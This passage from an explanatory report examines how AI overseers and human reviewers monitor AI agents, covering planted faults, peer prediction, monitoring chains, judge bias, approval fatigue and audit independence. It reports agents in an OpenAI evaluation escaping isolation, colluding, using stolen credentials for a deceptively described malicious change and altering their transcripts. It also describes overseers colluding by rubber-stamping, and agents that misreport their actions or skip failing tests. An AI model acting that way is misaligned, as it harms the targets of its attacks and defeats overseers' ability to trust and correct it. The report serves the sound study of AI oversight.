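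The tests also measure the overseer's recall, which is the share of faults it finds. If the company plants 200 faults and the overseer finds 150, its recall is 75%, give or take 6 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). This is a good estimate for real faults only if the planted ones resemble them. Suppose the 200 faults are 100 wrong numbers, of which the overseer finds 95, and 100 missing rules, of which it finds 55. If 80% of real faults are missing rules and the rest are wrong numbers, the overseer's recall in practice is about 63%. The company should therefore report recall separately for each kind of fault.

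The overseer must also be unable to tell when it is being tested. In Rahman's model, the principal sometimes secretly asks the worker to shirk, and the monitor has to discover this by watching. The contract fails if the worker tells the monitor. A similar leak can happen by accident with AI agents, because an instruction to skip the tax checks would appear in the coder's trace. The company could instead alter a copy of a finished trace and make sure the later steps are still consistent with the change.

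Asking a worker to shirk also wastes a day's work. Rahman suggests asking for something harmless instead, such as wearing different coloured socks. For the coder, this might be using an unusual variable name. An overseer that reports the name has probably read the code, but the company still doesn't know whether it would recognise a tax error.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Planting faults works only for mistakes the company can recognise. The company can't easily plant a questionable judgement, such as the planner's decision to leave annual contracts until last. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a method called peer prediction for situations like this, where people rate something and nobody can check the ratings. It uses one reviewer's report to forecast another's, and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the forecast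 is.

Suppose two overseers separately review the planner's decisions. The company knows that 80% of such decisions are sound and that a careful reader judges them correctly 90% of the time. If the first overseer finds a decision sound, the chance that the second will also call it sound is 88%. If the first finds it faulty, that chance falls to 35%. The company converts the first overseer's report into one of these two forecasts and pays:

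payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the second overseer reports "sound" and 0 if it reports "faulty". If the second overseer reads carefully and reports honestly, the first can expect the following.

| What the first overseer does | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Reads and reports truthfully | 0.86 |
| Says "sound" without reading | 0.79 |
| Says "faulty" without reading | 0.65 |

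Reading raises the payment by about 0.074. If reading costs 2, the company has to multiply all the payments by a little over 27 to make reading worthwhile.

A simple bonus for agreement fails when faults are rare, though it is easier to explain. If only 1% of decisions were faulty, an overseer that found a fault should still expect the other overseer to say "sound" 83% of the time, so it would earn more by hiding the fault. Under peer prediction, it does best by reporting the fault, because the 83% forecast is then more accurate than the 90% forecast implied by a report of "sound".

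The method has two serious weaknesses. The company has to know roughly how common faults are and how accurate a careful reader is, and honest reading is only one of the possible equilibria. If both overseers say "sound" every time without reading anything, each receives 0.99, more than the 0.86 they would receive for reading honestly. They can reach this outcome without communicating, since each only has to expect the other to do the same.

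### Putting monitors in a chain

*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) looks for contracts that rule out this kind of joint laziness. In its model, a principal understands one part of a project and hires agents to work on others. Each task has one of two possible answers, and related tasks often have the same one. An agent who works learns the answer to her own task, which helps to check other agents' answers to related tasks. The principal wants contracts under which rational agents will always work, even if they don't trust one another to do so.

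The cheapest such contract arranges the agents in a chain. The principal checks the first agent's report against what she already knows, so the first agent has a reason to work whatever the others do. Knowing this, the second agent can expect the first agent's report to be reliable, so the principal can use it to check the second agent's report. She then uses the second agent's report to check the third's, and so on.

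An agent receives a bonus when her report agrees with her monitor's. As in the earlier bonus formula, the smallest bonus that makes work worthwhile is the cost of effort divided by how much working raises the chance of earning it. Suppose effort costs 1, a guess agrees half the time, and honest answers to neighbouring tasks agree 90% of the time. The first agent's bonus is then 1 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 2.5, and its expected cost is 2.25. The second agent's task is further from what the principal knows, so honest answers agree with the principal's only 82% of the time. These are the expected costs under the three arrangements that Ichihashi and colleagues compare for two agents:

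| Arrangement | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal checks both | 2.25 | 2.56 | 4.81 |
| The principal checks the second, and both then check the first | 2.03 | 2.56 | 4.59 |
| Chain | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

The saving is small for two agents but grows further along a chain. If every link has 90% agreement, the fifth agent costs 2.25, compared with 4.05 if the principal checks her directly.

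The chain is deliberately designed to leave out some useful information. Once the second agent is working, her report is also evidence about the first agent's work, and Holmström's informativeness principle implies that the best contract would use it. Ichihashi and colleagues accept that contracts with mutual checking can be cheaper, but each agent's incentive would then depend on the other's, so both might stop working.

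In the billing project, a manager who understands German invoices could check the overseer of those invoices. That overseer's findings on the shared tax code could then help check the overseer of Swiss invoices. But the company might concentrate on areas the manager already understands, because they are easier to monitor. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest assigning tasks randomly and confidentially. Most overseers would work on widely spread tasks, but occasionally two would receive closely related ones and earn a large bonus if they agreed. Since no overseer could rule out being closely checked in this way, the company could cover unfamiliar areas with little extra monitoring.

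All of this depends on how often overseers agree when they guess, and two copies of the same model may guess alike. If guesses agreed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the bonus in the example would rise from 2.5 to 10, because agreement would be weaker evidence that either copy did the work.

### What takes the place of bribery between AI systems

A judge model can produce the kind of report a bribe would buy, even though bribery in Tirole's sense applies better to the model's vendor than to the model itself.

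One possible reason is that the judge and the agent have the same blind spots. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, used a judge model to score AI-written explanations of Romanian bills. They point out that the judge creates a second agency problem because it has its own limits. If commercial models learn from similar data, the judge may miss the most common failures. Lucau and Voicu don't measure this, but the phone-agent results described earlier provide some support, since judges from two model families misjudged many of the same runs.

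A judge might also favour its own model family. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Lucau and Voicu, found that models give higher scores to text they wrote themselves. Newer evidence on agents points the other way. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks in simulated iPhone apps, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, and people also marked some of the runs.

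| Agent | Runs that people marked | Passed by people | Passed by GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 | 35.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32 | 40.6% | 34.4% |

GPT-5.4 Mini judged its own runs more strictly than people did, and was about equally strict with Gemini's. It was lenient only towards a competitor's agent. Claude Opus 4.6 was also stricter than people on its own 128 runs, passing 30.5% of them.

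Jang and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 511 runs by the two OpenAI agents. If GPT-5.4 Mini had inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, Gemini should have passed fewer of these runs than GPT-5.4 Mini did. Gemini passed 3 percentage points more on average, and at least as many in each of the four groups of runs. This is consistent with the results from the two samples of 32, which are small.

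These results don't rule out judges favouring models from their own family. A phone screen shows whether a booking went through, so familiar style can do little to sway a judge. Panickssery and colleagues studied written summaries, where style matters more. An overseer that scores the planner's reasoning may be closer to the summary judges than to those in the phone tests.

The phone tests also show that choosing a judge from another model family isn't enough to ensure accurate scores. The larger GPT-5.4 passed only 20.3% of the Claude runs, while people passed 35.2%. It rejected 27 runs that people accepted, and accepted only one that they rejected. Bias against another family doesn't explain this well, since GPT-5.4 Mini was too lenient with the same runs. Picking a larger judge from a different provider would have made the scores less accurate, and only the comparison with people revealed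 this.

A third possibility is that the judge accepts the agent's account of what it did. A trace is mostly that account, including the agent's reasons for each step, and a reader who follows those reasons for thousands of lines may start to find them convincing. The best-documented example comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

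In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

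The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so in those cases copies of the model were reviewing other copies.

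The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues tried to check this work by hand but had to trust much of it. They expect that some errors remain.

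One case illustrates GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it is reading. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, partly because the agent had received approval from the other agents on the message board, even though they had no authority to give it.

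A second reader with the same weakness made the account less accurate. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected a lie. They found that different prompts produced somewhat better analysis. A sensible precaution for the billing company would be to have the overseer work out what happened from tool logs and instructions before it reads the agent's explanations.

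Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places. The alterations investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could check this because they had two separate records of the same events.

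An overseer that sees only suspicious runs can't tell how common the suspicious behaviour is. For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them a larger one, which included nearly every agent that had used the main message board.

### How independent the investigators were

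Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, which they needed for the analysis. OpenAI set the date range, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether the removals mattered. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. This gives readers some protection, because OpenAI can't hide that it has withheld something important.

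The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. In Tirole's terms, future access is a hidden reward, and it can have an effect even if nobody offers it. Because it isn't money, declining a fee doesn't remove it. The investigators could have been freer if OpenAI had been obliged to admit someone, whatever the previous report had found.

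The findings may still be right. The report criticises the agents' behaviour and is unusually open about its limits, and OpenAI provided more data when the investigators asked. But their access depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and another company might have refused.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on independence comes from pollution audits in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The plants had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a customer.

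For about half the plants, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other people to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which suggests that accurate reports changed the plants' behavior.

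The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. But the changes match the theory well, because random assignment and central payment weaken the relationship that makes hidden rewards possible, and repeat measurements test the auditor much as Ann tests Bob.

The same approach could work for AI overseers. Several companies could pay into a fund that randomly assigns each of them an overseer and has someone else recheck a sample of the overseer's scores. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could return to a chimney and measure again. An agent's run is over by the time anyone rechecks its score, so that person has to rely on the same stored records as the overseer. The fund would need rules about what companies must record and who holds the copies.

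Independent payment also wouldn't correct a judge model's errors. An honest audit firm that used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts would have the same trouble with it that METR and Redwood had. The company or the fund would still need to plant faults and compare the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps for managing the pace of AI development, the first of which was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to that first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it, though both commitments are voluntary.

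Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the difficulties that METR and Redwood faced. They would already be present when an incident began, so they wouldn't need an invitation afterwards. They could learn how the company keeps its records and notice when some are missing. With enough access, they could choose which runs to read.

Tirole's theory predicts a drawback to this arrangement. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months form relationships with them and may come to see problems as the staff do. They also depend on the company for daily access. Fixed terms, pay from an outside fund and a right to publish without the company's approval would reduce these risks. Fixed terms would also mean losing evaluators just as they came to know the systems well, so a company might stagger the terms.

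Some lawmakers want to require outside scrutiny, or at least disclosure of it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing their most capable models, but doesn't require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits.

A legal duty to undergo an audit would remove the worry that a critical report might end all outside access, but it wouldn't settle who chooses the auditor. Audits were already compulsory in Gujarat when auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the true figure was 59%.

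## What can human overseers do when agents act faster than people can read?

Most of the safeguards for AI overseers rely on people to plant the faults, check the flags and recheck a sample of the scores. In the earlier example of rare faults, the billing agents complete 10,000 runs. Even at 6 minutes each, reading them all would take one person 1,000 hours, about half a working year. People therefore have to choose what to read and how to divide their time among three kinds of work.

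| Task | Time | Knowledge | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | Seconds each, while the agent waits | What the command will do, and what the principal authorised | Frequent interruptions, nearly all about harmless actions |
| Reviewing selected cases | Minutes to hours each, usually after the run | The subject itself, such as tax rules, and how to read a trace | Long concentration on a few cases |
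| Setting and revising the rubric | Hours at the start, then more whenever a new kind of fault appears | What the principal wants, and how past runs went wrong | Occasional, but hard to rush |

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide the work in a similar way, into real-time monitoring, post-hoc auditing and steering.

### Approving single actions

Suppose the billing agents ask for permission 400 times a day. Approving the requests takes 100 minutes at 15 seconds each, but more than 13 hours at two minutes each, which might be enough time to look up what a command changes.

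Many people respond by no longer reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

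Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, so approval checks may be weakest where people delegate the most.

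Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. All these figures are self-reported.

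Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent's actions depends on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Most requests may well be harmless, since Apollo's Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand.

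A better test is whether people stop the harmful requests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The agent sometimes overreached, and people explicitly approved most of those actions. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, and these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. People may take less care in a simulation than with their own files, but the result fits what developers report about themselves.

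### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better habits won't solve this, because the way companies design agents works against the people who oversee them.

First, current designs overload users, who have to pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of plans and tool calls, and judge each request as an expert would. Under that load, people approve requests without much thought (approval fatigue) and accept a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong (automation bias).

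Second, people lose the skills they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect people who oversee AI agents to lose skills in the same way.

Third, weak oversight can feed back into training. If the coder's developer treats approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent explanation teaches the coder to write fluent explanations. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

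The evidence for the first step is good. Besides the approval studies, there is a survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 63% of developers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all the developers surveyed said this and also that agents had reduced their workload. 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. On automation bias, Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

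The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into earlier automation, on self-reports, and on studies of tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. To show that overseeing agents erodes skill, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after months of the work. Some evidence suggests the opposite. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have learned when to step in, though the records don't show whether they did so at the right moments.

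Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about decisions that need judgement, and presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and plants known errors in the agent's work |
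| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, and shifts for long runs |
| Role design | The overseer knows the subject, gains nothing from approving the work, and has no output target that punishes careful checking |

They recommend combining several of these, but don't test the combination. Yan's result is a reason to be careful with rules that people write in advance, which can let more through than a tired person would. Showing changes together looks more promising. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands. That is only a correlation, and careful developers may be more likely both to inspect the comparison and to reject risky actions.

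Planting known errors is probably the best remedy to start with, because it also measures how serious the problem is at a given company. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data to judge staff, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Role design conflicts with how most coding agents work, because the person who approves the action is usually the one who wants the task finished.

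### Reviewing selected cases

When AI overseers choose which cases people review, people can spend longer on each one. In the earlier example, a single overseer raised 575 flags in 10,000 runs, and a second overseer cut these to 101. At 6 minutes a case, checking 575 flags takes 57.5 hours, and checking 101 takes about 10.

Both sets of flags contain around 80 real faults, so the saving is smaller if real faults take longer to check than false alarms. If a person needs 30 minutes to confirm a fault and 6 to dismiss a false alarm, the 575 flags take about 90 hours to check and the 101 take about 43.

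The reviewer's own accuracy is also easy to overestimate. Someone who confirms all of the 101 flags without reading them is right about 80% of the time, and someone who dismisses all of the 575 flags is right 86% of the time. The company can detect both habits by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows, including some sound runs. Adding 20 such cases to the 101 flags takes two more hours.

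Reading a random sample of the remaining runs is a slow way to find what the overseers missed. They missed 19 faults among 9,899 runs, so a person would have to read about 520 runs, or 52 hours' worth, to find one. Planting faults is a much faster way to measure the overseers' recall. A small random sample can still reveal common problems that nobody thought to plant.

Cybersecurity shows what happens when too many flags reach people. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of them experience burnout. Theirs is an opinion piece, and burnout has causes besides alerts. But they also point out that sorting alerts quickly doesn't equip someone to judge whether an agent made a defensible decision. For example, an accountant may have to review the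 billing flags because a security analyst wouldn't recognise a wrong tax line.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks whether loan applications comply with the rules. The billing company could apply this by having people review every flag on code that sends invoices, but only a sample of flags on documentation.

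### Finding the decisions that matter in a long trace

A reviewer can't read a long trace in six minutes, so they need to know where to look. Suppose the coder skips 40 customers because their addresses are incomplete and mentions this once, in the middle of the trace. Every test passes. Skipping those customers may be reasonable, but the company would want to make that decision itself.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a method for bringing such decisions to the user's attention. It works on a trace as follows:

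1. A program splits the trace into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call with its result.
2. The program groups the pieces that belong to one activity, which puts the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's report side by side.
3. It groups activities by task, and links a task to any earlier one that it refers to.
4. A judge model reads the rearranged trace, names the decision that most needs the user's confirmation, and cites one or two pieces of evidence.

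The first three steps don't use a language model and only organise the evidence, so the result still depends on what the judge model rates as important. A similar procedure, applied to finished code, groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on AgentMonBench, a benchmark they built with three parts of 100 examples each. In the first, they deleted requirements from a task document, and the judge had to notice that the code followed rules the document no longer mentioned. In the second, they changed five behaviours in each program without making its existing tests fail. The third uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and the judge had to identify that decision.

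Eight models took the test with the ordinary files or trace, and again with the organised evidence. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Missing requirements found | Changed behaviours understood | Disputed decisions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
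| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The method improved 21 of the 24 scores, most of them slightly. On the real sessions, the share of answers that cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from 51% to 56% on average. The models ran with extended reasoning off or low, so they might do better at a higher setting. Two other language models assigned the scores in the table, and they sometimes disagreed about which version was better.

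In the main test on real sessions, every trace contained a decision that the user should have confirmed. A company doesn't know in advance which sessions contain one, so false alarms matter too. Sun and colleagues therefore tested three of the models on 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without. With the organised evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that needed attention, up from 46% without it, and its false-positive rate fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna was of little use with or without the organised evidence, since even with it the model flagged 84% of the sessions that needed no attention.

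If 20 of every 100 sessions contain a decision worth confirming, GLM-5.3 would raise about 38 flags without the method, with 24% correct, and about 24 flags with it, with 46% correct. At 6 minutes per flag, the method would cut checking time from 3.8 hours to 2.4, but the user would still not be told about 9 of the 20 decisions.

These results don't establish that the method helps people verify an agent's work, because the experiments tested models, not people. The evidence closest to real use comes from five research tasks that Sun and colleagues adapted from known failures. Codex performed each task once with the method built in and once without. It disclosed the important problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. Using the method on one task, Codex found that data meant for checking a model had entered the training set, and it rejected the apparent improvement.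 Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether users made better decisions or reached them faster.

### Expectations that nobody wrote down

A reviewer can score only what the rubric covers, and users often don't realize what they expected until an agent does something else. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. An agent can fail in this way even when it finishes the task. For example, the billing coder might produce correct invoices but also rename database tables that the accounts department uses.

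Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. It identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds in seven groups. They left out cases where the agent simply couldn't do the task.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
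| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Changes things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals a customer's details |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips the failing tests so that the rest pass |

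The shares reflect what people post about, and most of the posts concern coding. In a second study, 73 experienced users each read short scenarios for five kinds of failure. The number of participants who had experienced a kind of failure had almost no correlation with how often Reddit users reported it. The list is therefore a good source of rubric items but a poor guide to how to weight them.

The study also suggests how to write a rubric. When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading the scenarios, participants collectively recognised all 23 from experience. A company that asks its staff what could go wrong will probably get a short list, so it should show them concrete cases and ask which would matter.

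Participants thought the most serious failures would be the hardest to notice. The clearest example was an agent that bypasses a security control. These are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. But if the participants are right, users' complaints will mostly concern the less serious problems, and the company will need tool logs and planted faults to find the more serious ones.

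The most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions, which accounted for 36% of the strategies participants described. Other strategies were to restrict the agent's permissions or check its work by hand. If the billing company tells the coder to stay within the task, it should add the same rule to the overseer's rubric to find out whether the instruction worked. It should then rescore some old traces with the new rubric, because a fall in the coder's score might otherwise reflect only the stricter standard.

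### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

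Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action or read every trace. A company could have AI overseers screen the runs, as long as people can understand the system and stop it. But the article doesn't set the share of faults that human overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to address whether people can realistically follow them.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Moving billing code is probably not a high-risk use, but deciding which customers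 get credit would be.
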